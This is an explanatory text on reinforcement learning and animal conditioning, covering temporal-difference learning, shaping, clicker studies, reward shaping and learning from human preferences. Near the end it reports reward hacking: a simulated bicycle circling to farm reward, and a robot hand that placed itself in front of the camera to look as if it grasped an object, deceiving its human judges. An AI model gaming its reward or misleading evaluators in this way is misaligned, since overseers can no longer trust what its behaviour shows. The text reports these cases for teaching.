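Here r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now). Similarly, a driver who meets a traffic jam on the way home revises the expected arrival time immediately, without waiting until the journey ends.

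Lecture slides from Princeton University (2022) compare this rule with the Rescorla-Wagner rule for a single cue. The two rules differ only in what they move the prediction toward, which is the outcome in Rescorla-Wagner and the reward plus the next prediction, V(next), in TD. If no further reward can follow, V(next) is 0 and the two rules are the same.

This is enough to produce second-order conditioning. Suppose the tone has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the tone follows the light, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5 although no food has come. No food follows the tone either, so the tone's value falls to 0.5. If the trials continue without food, the light's value stays at 0.5 on the second trial, drops to 0.375 on the third, and later fades toward 0. In this simple version, second-order conditioning therefore fades,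 but the light does not become an inhibitor.

### Four trials with a cue, a delay and a reward

An animal hears a cue, waits through a delay, and receives a reward of 1. We give the cue and the delay one state each, with values that start at 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value before the cue stays at 0.

| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error when the delay begins | Error at reward |
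|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

On the first trial, nothing predicts the reward, so it produces an error of 1. This raises the value of the delay state to 0.5 and leaves the cue's value at 0. On the second trial, the move from the cue to the delay produces an error of 0.5, because the delay now predicts reward, and this raises the cue's value to 0.25. The reward then produces an error of only 0.5, which raises the delay's value to 0.75. On the third trial, the onset of the cue produces an error for the first time. This error equals the cue's value, 0.25, because nothing predicted the cue. By the end of that trial the cue's value has reached 0.5, so its onset on the fourth trial produces an error of 0.5.

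Learning moves the error from the reward to the cue, the earliest event that predicts it. The errors in each row still add up to 1 because nothing predicts the cue. After many trials, the error is 1 at the cue and 0 at the delay and at the reward.

If the reward now does not arrive, at the end of the delay r is 0, V(next) is 0 and V(now) is 1, so δ = −1. The error comes at the moment the reward was due, even though nothing happens then. Neuroscientists later found that many dopamine neurons respond to unexpected, predicted and omitted rewards in a pattern similar to δ.

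The error moves backward one state at a time because each update in this example changes only the state the animal has just left. An eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states, speeds this up. If the cue's trace is at half strength when the first reward arrives, the cue's value immediately rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the error at cue onset appears on the second trial instead of the third. Not every TD rule therefore produces the gradual backward shift typical of the simplest one.

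### One error for predictions and actions

So far, the animal has only made predictions. In the pole-balancing program of 1983, the same TD error trained both the critic, which predicts, and the actor, which chooses actions. After each step, the critic adds a fraction of δ to the value of the situation just left, and the actor adds a fraction of δ to its preference for the action just taken. Actions with higher preferences become more likely. *Statistical Models of Conditioning* (Dayan and Long, 1997) also describes how one prediction error can train both prediction and choice.

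Suppose the dog sits one time in ten when its trainer raises a hand, and its critic correctly predicts 0.1 of a treat. If the dog sits and gets the treat, δ is 0.9, and its preference for sitting rises a lot. If it jumps and gets nothing, δ is −0.1, and its preference for jumping falls slightly. Once the dog sits nine times in ten, its critic predicts 0.9. A rewarded sit now gives an error of only 0.1, while a jump gives −0.9, so the missing treat has nine times the effect it had before because the dog expected more.

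The critic uses δ as an error in Widrow and Hoff's sense, but the actor uses it only as an evaluation, like the food Thorndike's cats received, so the actor still has to try different actions. The policy-gradient methods that engineers use to train language models adjust action probabilities in a similar way.

The equation also accounts for conditioned reinforcers. Food and the prediction of food both add to δ, so either can strengthen the preceding action.

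A learner can turn values into actions without an actor. Jensen describes an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next situation. This agent must know where each action leads. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does not need that knowledge because it stores a value for each action in each situation. Its error is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value of the action just taken. Both learners can come to choose the same actions as an actor-critic, so watching an animal choose well does not reveal which of these methods, if any, its brain uses.

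### How well TD fits conditioning experiments

Psychologists can test such models against many conditioning results. For a 2012 issue of the journal *Learning & Behavior*, modellers had to address a list of results agreed in advance, use the same settings for every simulation and share their programs. Alonso and Schmajuk published the list, which has more than 80 results in 12 groups. The rule about settings matters because a model with adjustable numbers can fit many results one at a time even if no single set of numbers fits them all.

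TD's entry was by Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012). *Evaluating the TD model of classical conditioning* tested the model on a range of tasks that nobody had tried it on before, using three assumptions about how an animal represents a cue from moment to moment. The TD rule does not specify this, and the choice affects what the model predicts. In the simplest version, "presence", a single element is on for as long as the cue lasts. In the "complete serial compound", each moment after the start of the cue has its own element, much as the cue and the delay had separate states in the example above. "Microstimuli" are overlapping elements that come on one after another, with the later ones weaker and more spread out, so the learner's sense of time becomes less precise as the wait goes on.

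*SSCC TD*, a 2014 paper that proposed an extension of TD, reports that standard TD can account for blocking, second-order conditioning and responses that peak near the time of reward. TD also correctly predicts a result that the Rescorla-Wagner rule gets wrong. Suppose a tone already predicts the outcome perfectly, and the experimenter adds a light that comes on before the tone and stays on with it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule there is no prediction error, so the tone keeps its strength and blocks the light. In TD with the presence representation, the light gains value when the tone comes on. The two together then predict too much, so both lose value when the outcome arrives. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ at 1, the tone's value falls from 1 to 0.56 in two trials and eventually reaches 0, while the light's value reaches 1. Kehoe and two colleagues reported in 1987 that animals do respond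 much less to the old cue after such training, though Alonso and Schmajuk mark this result, too, as not yet widely shown.

TD does not explain latent inhibition. If an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it is later slower to learn that the tone predicts food. In TD, the tone starts with a value of 0 and no reward follows, so every error is 0 + 0 − 0 and the value stays at 0. When food later follows the tone, the model learns as fast as it would with a new tone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule fails for the same reason.

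A lower learning rate for familiar cues would produce the delay. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, simulated a version of TD in which the learning rate for each cue depends on how uncertain the learner is about it. Hearing the tone without food makes the learner more certain that the tone means nothing. With the settings in his simulations, ten such exposures would reduce the learning rate for a single cue from about 0.5 to a little over 0.1.

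In three experiments by Bonardi, Brilot and Jennings (2016), described in *Learning About the CS During Latent Inhibition*, rats responded less to a familiar sound than to a new cue, as expected. But their responding to the familiar sound rose more steeply as the food approached, which suggests that they timed the food better with that sound. This happened even when the sound had lasted a different length of time during the earlier exposures. A single learning rate for each cue does not obviously explain both slower conditioning and better timing.

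Extinction is another problem. If food stops following a cue, the basic rules reduce the cue's value to 0, as if the model had never learned. Animals stop responding too, but they may start again after some time has passed, in a new place, or after the experimenter gives them food without the cue, so they evidently keep some of what they learned. Inhibitors are also a problem. Under the same rules, presenting an inhibitor without food should raise its negative value back to 0, because getting nothing is better than the bad result it predicted. In animals, it remains an inhibitor. A modeller can fix this by not letting the total prediction fall below zero, but that adds an assumption to the original theory.

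Adding up the predictions of separate cues also has limits. An animal can learn that food follows a tone alone or a light alone, but never the two together. If the tone and the light are each worth 1, their sum is 2, but the correct prediction is 0. No pair of values for the tone and the light gets all three predictions right. The extended model in *SSCC TD* gives the combination its own element, which could take a value of −2 to bring the sum to 0. Dayan and Long proposed instead that animals use attention to select among the available cues, rather than always adding their predictions.

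Timing produces more failures. Luzardo and colleagues compared models on ten results that mostly involve both conditioning and timing. TD with the complete serial compound could explain three, one of them only if its learning rate varied, and part of a fourth. With microstimuli it explained the same three and parts of two others. Neither version could explain a result in which rats learn that a tone signals food after a short wait and a light signals food after a longer one. When both come on together, the rats respond most at a time roughly in between. Luzardo and colleagues' own model fully explained eight of the ten, but they had looked for results that would test its mechanisms, and they judged the rival models by reasoning, without simulations. The scores show where TD is weak, but not how well it would explain a representative sample of conditioning experiments.

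Prével and Krebs (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus*, review experiments that cast doubt on the role of the prediction error. In TD, a second-order cue gains value because it comes before a rise in the prediction. A new cue that starts with or after the trained one doesn't come before such a rise, yet people and animals can still learn about it. Prével and Krebs think that people and animals form a representation of how events are arranged in time and use it to work out what to expect, which would be closer to model-based learning.

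*Computational Models of Classical Conditioning* (Balkenius and Morén, 1998) simulated TD and four other models, and all five had trouble with some of the animal data. It would be unreasonable to expect one short equation to fit all of it. TD's strength is that it explains blocking, second-order conditioning and some timing with a single rule that also works in machines.

### The same equation from different mechanisms

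When Bush and Mosteller's equation fits an animal's learning curve well, the fit is only weak evidence about what produces the curve, because many processes that settle toward a limit follow the same equation. A cup of coffee, for example, cools this way, losing a roughly fixed fraction of its remaining heat above room temperature each minute.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of explanation: the problem to solve, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. The Princeton slides separate the first two, treating the problem as predicting future reward as well as possible and TD as one algorithm that solves it. Widrow and Hoff's networks and Kamin's rats have completely different physical mechanisms, even though the same rule describes both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychologists and applied mathematicians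 developed similar algorithms at the same time, perhaps because they faced the same problem. Anything that improves its predictions from experience has to use the difference between its predictions and what happened.

The same symbol in a shared equation can stand for different things. Jensen gives three interpretations of the discount factor γ. The learner may care less about later rewards, there may be a constant chance that the situation will end before those rewards arrive, or γ may just make learning less noisy. The last is a convenience for engineers, who generally drop discounting when they measure how well a trained agent performs. A modeller may use the same γ in an equation for an animal because the animal prefers food now to food later.

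Blocking has more than one possible explanation. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the rat never learns much about the light. Under comparator theories, which the course chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* treats as rivals to the Rescorla-Wagner approach, the rat learns that the light goes with the outcome but does not act on it because the noise is a better predictor. Kamin's test can't distinguish between these explanations because the rat behaves the same way under both.

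An experimenter can try to separate the two explanations by presenting the noise many times without the outcome after the blocking experiment, then testing the light again. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light's strength stays low because the light is absent on those trials. But if the rat had learned about the light all along, it might now respond to it. Blaisdell and two colleagues reported such a recovery in 1999, but Holland did not find one in a study published the same year.

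## Trainers' methods, trainers' failures, and their use on machines

A reward can strengthen only what an animal has already done, so trainers need another way to get a response that no animal makes unprompted. A pigeon, for example, will not bowl a small ball at toy pins on its own. Trainers teach such responses by shaping, in which they reward something the animal already does, then only something a little closer to the goal, and continue in small steps. Engineers began using shaping on machines in the 1990s and the clicker soon afterwards, and some of their machines failed in ways that animals had not.

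### A pigeon learns to bowl

During the Second World War, Skinner proposed using pigeons to steer bombs. *Pigeon in a Box* (Fernandez and Lattal, 2025) traces the idea to a train journey in 1940, when Skinner watched a flock of birds turning in flight alongside the train. Crair reports that Skinner tried crows first, found them too hard to handle, and switched to pigeons from a shop that supplied Chinese restaurants. Skinner explains in *Pigeons in a Pelican* that a lens in the nose of the bomb projected an image of the target onto a plate, and the pigeon pecked at the image. If the target drifted off centre, the pecks let more air through the valves on one side, which corrected the steering.

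The pigeons did this well. One held a mock missile on a street intersection in an aerial map for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. But when a committee of leading scientists saw a live pigeon at work in early 1944, they could hardly keep from laughing, and the government soon ended the project.

The year before, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, Skinner's group had learned something more lasting, which was how to shape an animal's behavior by hand. While waiting for a government decision, Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Automatic equipment had delivered the food in Skinner's earlier experiments, but this time he disconnected the feeder switch and worked it by hand, according to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*. He rewarded the pigeon for looking at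 the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder, and the bird was soon knocking the ball all over its compartment. The result "amazed us", he later wrote in *Cumulative Record* (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). Breland was so impressed that he gave up a career in psychology to train animals commercially.

Peterson points out in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that a 1937 paper gave the impression that Skinner had shaped rats by hand to press a lever. Some forty years later Skinner admitted that he had not yet done so, but "was sure it could be done". He was also not the first to reward an animal in steps. One of the trainers who answered Thorndike's questionnaire in the 1890s knew how to build up a horse's trick from a single rewarded movement, and Fernandez and Lattal put "discovery" in quotation marks. Skinner himself wrote that the principle was not new, and thought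 he had contributed a better understanding of the conditions under which it works.

### A shaping plan, step by step

Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* explained the method to the public in 1951. Peterson believes it was the first article to use the word "shaping" and the first to describe a clicker as a training signal. In one exercise, the reader teaches a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose.

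The reader starts when the dog is hungry, perhaps just before its dinner, and uses pieces of food so small that 30 or 40 of them will hardly reduce its appetite. The reader then sets up a signal by sounding a "cricket", a small clicking toy, tossing a piece of food, waiting half a minute, and repeating. The dog will probably beg, and food given then would strengthen the begging, so the reader sounds the cricket only when the dog has turned away. The signal is ready when the dog goes straight to the feeding place at the sound.

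The reader can now start shaping, rewarding any movement if the dog just sits there. Once the dog is moving about, the reader gives a click and food only for a turn toward the cupboard, then only for a step toward it, then only for a movement that brings the nose near the handle, and finally only for a touch. Timing matters because, according to Skinner, "a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect". If the reader raises the requirement too soon, the rewards stop and the dog may no longer even face the cupboard. The reader can fix this by going back a step and rewarding the dog for facing it again.

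Skinner let the trainer judge when to raise the requirement. Smith and Davis (2008), in *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, set numerical criteria instead when they taught dogs to touch a traffic cone with their noses at the word "touch". The trainer first rewarded the dog for looking at the cone or touching it. She then held food in front of the cone, and moved on when the dog had looked within five seconds on two trials in a row. Next she pointed at the cone while saying "touch", until the dog had touched it within five seconds on five trials in a row. Finally she stopped pointing, and the dog had to succeed ten times in a row. If a dog did nothing for a minute, she went back to the previous cue for one trial.

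People can also shape behaviour without meaning to. Skinner describes a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume and then responds only to louder requests. By raising the requirement as a trainer would, she teaches the child to shout.

In reinforcement learning terms, shaping of this kind changes the reward rule during training. A turn of the head earns food in the first minute and nothing in the third. Shaping also depends on variation in what the learner does. If a dog always lifted its head to the same height, the trainer would have no higher lift to reward. This is the exploration problem again, but the trainer makes it easier by always asking for something the dog is already likely to do by chance.

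Skinner assured his readers that even a beginner could teach the cupboard lesson in about five minutes. Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way himself. A sceptical writer for LOOK magazine brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner stuck horizontal stripes on the wall to judge the height of her head. He paired the photographer's flash with cubes of beef, then used it in place of a click. The training took twenty minutes, though Peterson thinks luck helped. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and the stripes probably gave Agnes something to aim at.

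### Does a clicker speed up learning?

A clicker makes a short, distinctive double click. The trainer presses it at the moment the animal does the right thing, and then gives it food. After enough pairings with food, the click should become a conditioned reinforcer.

Temporal-difference learning gives a reason to expect a click to help. Suppose a dog touches a cone, turns to look at the trainer, and then gets food. Without a click, the prediction error comes when the food arrives, and the dog's most recent action is then the turn. If the dog has already learned that a click predicts food, and the trainer clicks at the touch, the error comes at the touch, so the touch gets the credit. The click should help more when the food takes longer to arrive.

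Pryor, who has done much to popularise clicker training, gives three reasons it should work. The click may be rewarding in itself, it may mark which action earned the food, or it may bridge the gap until the food arrives. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) reviews the same three possibilities. These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching a dog, and the temporal-difference account combines them.

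Smith and Davis trained 35 basenjis in their owners' homes, 18 with a click followed by food and 17 with food alone. The clicker dogs needed about 52 trials to learn the touching task and the others about 62, but that difference could easily be due to chance in groups so small. Both groups then practised, getting food for about half of their touches, and again showed no clear difference.

The groups did differ when the food stopped. Dogs that still heard a click for each touch kept going for roughly 40 trials, against 25 for dogs that got nothing. The click may have become rewarding, but less had also changed for the clicker dogs. Gilchrist and colleagues (2021) note that such dogs may find it harder to tell that training has ended, or that the sound may excite or frustrate them. A group that heard clicks at random moments during this phase would help separate these explanations.

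Most later experiments also found no gain in learning speed. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, taught 51 dogs a new behaviour with a clicker, a spoken word or food alone, and all three groups learned it and applied it in new conditions equally well. In the first of three experiments by Gilchrist and colleagues, three groups of 30 dogs learned to sit and stay for longer and longer. The dogs that got only food progressed significantly further than the dogs that also heard a word of praise, and the clicker dogs came in between. The other two experiments, on touching targets with the nose, found no significant differences. *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed breed shelter puppies* also reports no significant differences among 60 puppies learning to wave a paw, a movement the trainers had to build up in several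 steps. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research, describes an experiment with 60 horses in which adding a clicker neither sped up learning nor prolonged responding after the food stopped.

The exception is a recent study, *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, in which Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) trained 28 young Labradors to find a target odour in a line-up and signal where it was. The reward was a ball. The 14 dogs trained with a clicker needed fewer trials than the 14 trained with the ball alone. They also gave the signal more accurately, located the odour more precisely when searching an open area, and kept working longer when they stopped getting the ball.

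The delay before the reward may explain why these results differ. In the basenji experiment, the food bowl was within a metre of the trainer and the food arrived about a second after the click, so the click had almost no delay to bridge. A dog searching for an odour may be some distance from its handler, who needs time to deliver a ball. Other differences could also be responsible, since the Labradors came from a single breeding programme, worked for a toy and had a harder task. Training dogs on one task with several delays, with and without a click, would test whether delay is the reason. For now, the evidence suggests that trainers don't need a clicker if they can deliver food quickly, though it may help when they can't.

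### The raccoon and the pig

Keller Breland and his wife Marian, who had also worked on Project Pigeon, opened a business in 1947 to train animals with Skinner's methods. In their first report, *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology* (Breland and Breland, 1951), they boasted that they could "outstrip old-time professional animal trainers in speed and economy". But by 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, and had seen some of them stop doing what they had learned. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes five cases in detail.

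One was a tame raccoon with a good appetite. The Brelands wanted it to put coins in a metal box for a display about saving money. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior got worse over time even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

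Pigs had a similar job, carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first a pig would run back and forth eagerly. After some weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, but when they made it hungrier, the rooting got stronger. Eventually the pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and was not earning enough food to live on. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

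The other three cases concerned chickens. About a fifth of the chickens that the Brelands trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor instead. They nearly always started doing this only after the capsules began to roll. Chickens that had learned to play a baseball game by pulling a loop became wildly excited when the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, and chased the ball all over the field. More than half of the chickens that had only to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds began scratching at it. The Brelands made use of the scratching by adding a tune and advertising a dancing chicken. One bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day.

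Skinner's theory might explain the scratching. The chicken was scratching when the food came, so the food may have strengthened the scratching by accident, and the only drawback for the bird was the effort. The raccoon and the pig are harder to explain, because their new behaviour delayed the food or prevented it. A learner that prefers earlier rewards should have stopped rubbing and rooting.

The Brelands named the pattern instinctive drift. When an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour that resembles the trained response, the instinctive behaviour gradually replaces the trained one, even if the animal loses food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, perhaps to get the shell off a crayfish. Pigs root for food, and chickens scratch the ground before eating and hammer at seed pods and insects. The Brelands concluded that conditioning theory was wrong to assume that animals arrive as blank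 slates, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally well.

### What the Brelands' cases can establish

A few good cases can refute a general claim. One after another, the Brelands' pigs rooted their coins until they went short of food, which is strong evidence against any theory that implies a hungry animal will keep doing whatever brings food fastest. The Brelands were also unusually good witnesses, because they had trained with Skinner, had 14 years of experience, and lost money on each failure.

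We can learn much less from the Brelands' cases about how often such failures occur. They chose their examples "more or less at random", but only from their failures. They give rough percentages for two of the chicken displays and none for the raccoons or the pigs. Most of their work evidently succeeded. According to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, the business trained over 15,000 animals of 140 species in 47 years. In a 2001 interview quoted there, Marian said that she and Keller had never meant to abandon operant conditioning, though many of Skinner's followers, and at first Skinner himself, thought they had.

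The cases also do not establish the cause. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought they looked more like Pavlov's conditioning than like the law of effect. The coin regularly came before food, so the animal may have learned that the coin predicted food and started treating it as food. This would explain why the rubbing grew with training and why hunger made the rooting worse. It also fits a later laboratory finding, described in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, that pigeons peck at a lit key that merely predicts grain. The Brelands could have tested the idea by giving some pigs coins that were unrelated to food. If those pigs had rooted the coins just as much, prediction could not have been the reason. But the two explanations overlap, because even on Staddon and Simmelhag's account, inherited behaviour makes a pig root a food signal and a raccoon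 rub it.

### Robots and a circling bicycle

In *Robot Shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti applied Skinner's method to simulated robots and small real ones, which learned simple behaviours such as approaching a light. The learning system was a collection of if-then rules. It strengthened rules that led to reward and bred new ones from the most successful. The trainer was also a program, which watched the robot and rewarded moves in the right direction. Training worked best when both the robot's control system and the order of the lessons matched the structure of the task. For a task with several parts, this could mean, as it often does in animal training, teaching each part separately and then teaching when to use each one.

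In *Robotic Clicker Training* (2002), Frédéric Kaplan, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and two specialists in dog behaviour programmed an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, so that a person could teach it unusual movements and sequences with a signal that worked like a click. They argued that the method suited pet robots because the owner could build a new trick out of things the robot already did. The work showed that the method could be made to work, but not that it was faster than other methods. The engineers also had to supply a substitute for the appetite that makes the click effective with a real dog.

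If the only reward comes at the goal, a learner that moves at random may never reach it and so never learn anything. Engineers can solve this problem by adding frequent rewards for progress, a method they call "reward shaping". The extra rewards usually follow a fixed rule throughout training, whereas Skinner, in his own shaping, kept raising the requirement for a reward.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found out why this matters in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their program had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal by turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. In early experiments, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled near the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The program received reward on the half of each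 circle that headed toward the goal and received no penalty on the other half. Riding in wide circles is also very stable. The cover of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook was later based on some of the program's tracks.

The bicycle program and the raccoon both failed to do what their trainers wanted, but for nearly opposite reasons. The program's designers had specified the wrong reward, and the program found a way to earn more of it. A better reward rule would fix that. The Brelands had rewarded the right behavior, but the raccoon rubbed the coins instead, even though it got less food as a result, so there was no obvious rule that would have fixed the problem.

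### A bonus that cannot be farmed

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer first gives every situation a number, Φ, which they call its potential. It should be higher in situations that seem closer to success. The bonus for each step is then

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where γ is the discount factor. The program receives this bonus on top of the ordinary reward. It gains when the potential rises and pays when the potential falls.

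Suppose a bicycle starts 10 steps from its goal, takes three steps toward it, and then takes three steps back. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer, and let γ be 1. A naive bonus adds 1 to the reward for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away.

| Step | Distance before and after | Naive bonus | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | +1 | +1 |
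| 2 | 9 to 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 to 7 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 7 to 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 to 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 9 to 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | +3 | 0 |

The bicycle earns 3 per loop under the naive bonus and can repeat the loop forever. A loop of any length or route earns nothing under the formula, because the bicycle ends at the potential it started from.

The same cancellation works with discounting. Over two steps, the first bonus is γΦ(1) − Φ(0). The second is γΦ(2) − Φ(1), which is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later. Adding them cancels the Φ(1) terms and leaves γ²Φ(2) − Φ(0). Over a longer run, only the first and last terms remain. The last term is zero if the designer gives the final situation a potential of zero, and it shrinks toward zero in a task that never ends. That leaves −Φ(0), which depends only on where the program started, so every policy gets the same total bonus and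 the best policy doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a bonus may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and a badly chosen Φ can send the program the wrong way for a long time before it recovers. In Ng, Harada and Russell's own grid-crossing tests, even a rough estimate of the distance to the goal sped up learning considerably. The ideal potential is the true value of each situation, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for a learning program. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for common methods that learn values, adding this bonus has the same effect as starting the program with Φ as its first guess at those values. The bonus can therefore be seen as a hint to the learner that leaves its goal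 unchanged.

Dog trainers cannot apply the formula directly, because they can't take back a treat when the dog turns away. In principle, a dog in Skinner's cupboard lesson could get food for turning toward the cupboard, then turn away and back again for more. Skinner's plan prevents this by raising the requirement after a few rewards, so that turning toward the cupboard no longer earns food.

### People as trainers of software

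A person can also reward a program by hand, as Skinner rewarded his pigeon. In TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, instead of treating the signals as rewards to accumulate (Knox, 2009). Because people react late, it spreads each signal over the actions of the previous fraction of a second or so.

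TAMER ignores future signals altogether. This is sensible if the person has already taken the future into account. Someone who approves of a move in a game usually means that it will lead to something good, so the approval is closer to a value than to a reward. Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris and on a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. People with no expertise could train it. By the third game of Tetris, the programs they trained were clearing about 65 lines per game, when programs learning from the score alone had typically cleared almost none. After thousands of games, however, the best of the programs that learned from the score cleared hundreds of thousands.

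Knox argued that designers of such systems should start from how people actually give reward, and several later experiments studied this. In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and colleagues compared two accounts of how people use praise. On one account, people use praise as trainers use food, to make an action more frequent in a learner that seeks reward. On the other, people use praise to show which actions are right, and expect the learner to work out what the praise means. The two accounts predict different patterns of praise. Someone training a reward-seeker should make sure that it cannot gain reward overall by going round in circles, whereas someone communicating can praise every correct step and only mildly criticise a wrong one.

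The participants mostly used feedback to communicate. In one task they taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a door without trampling a garden. They often praised steps along the path so generously that a dog could have earned more by stepping off and on again than by going through the door. This was the same mistake Randløv and Alstrøm made, though it would not be a mistake with a learner that understood what the participants meant. TAMER can learn from this kind of praise because it never adds up future rewards, so the total praise available from a loop doesn't affect its choices.

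People's praise also depends on what they expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), James MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed people a virtual dog whose behaviour had been improving, staying the same or getting worse. The dog's final performance was the same in each case, but people rated it more favourably when the dog had been improving. An ordinary reward rule would give the same behaviour the same number every time. These ratings were more like a prediction error, or the judgement of a trainer who has raised the requirement. They therefore designed an algorithm that uses a person's feedback in the same way that the actor in an actor-critic program uses δ.

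Pressing a button for every action takes a lot of human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues asked people for something easier. A person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each moment of behaviour a number that would explain these choices. If its numbers add up to A for one clip and B for the other, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

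e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.73. If the person chooses the second clip, training adjusts the reward model's numbers to raise the probability it gives to that choice. Meanwhile, the first program uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the reward the model predicts, and produces new clips to compare.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward rule for backflips by hand is hard. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons came close to the results of programs that had the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less even. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. The method later became the starting point for training language models with human feedback.

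Human judgments sometimes trained a program better than the game's official score did. In the racing game Enduro, a program scores only by passing other cars, which an untrained program acting at random rarely does. The human judges preferred clips that showed any progress toward passing a car, so they shaped the program's behavior without being asked to.

But a reward model can be wrong, and a program that learns from it will exploit its errors. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons during training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The judges could be wrong too. In a 2017 account of the work, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only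 appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth.

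## Laboratory behaviour that simple reward learning does not predict

The Brelands ran a business and had no control groups, so they could only guess why their animals misbehaved. Other psychologists have tested the assumptions behind reward learning one at a time in controlled experiments.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning stores a value for each action or situation. It changes that value only when the learner repeats the action or meets the situation again and the outcome is better or worse than predicted. Computer scientists call this model-free learning, because the learner has no model of where its actions lead. The basic version also treats reward as fixed, so a food pellet that was worth 1 yesterday is worth 1 today. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and uses that knowledge to work out values when it has to choose.

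### Rats that learned a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units, once a day for 17 days. The first group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure of the results, shows this group's errors dropping sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. The group caught up with the rats that had found food from the start and even ran faster, according to *Tell me why*, an article on memory. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

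Temporal-difference learning in its basic form predicts that the rat learns nothing during the ten days without food. Every value starts at 0 and no reward arrives, so there is no error to learn from. On day 11 the third group should perform as the first group did on day 1. A long eligibility trace would let one meal change values far back along the route, but it would do the same for the rats that found food on day 1, and they improved gradually.

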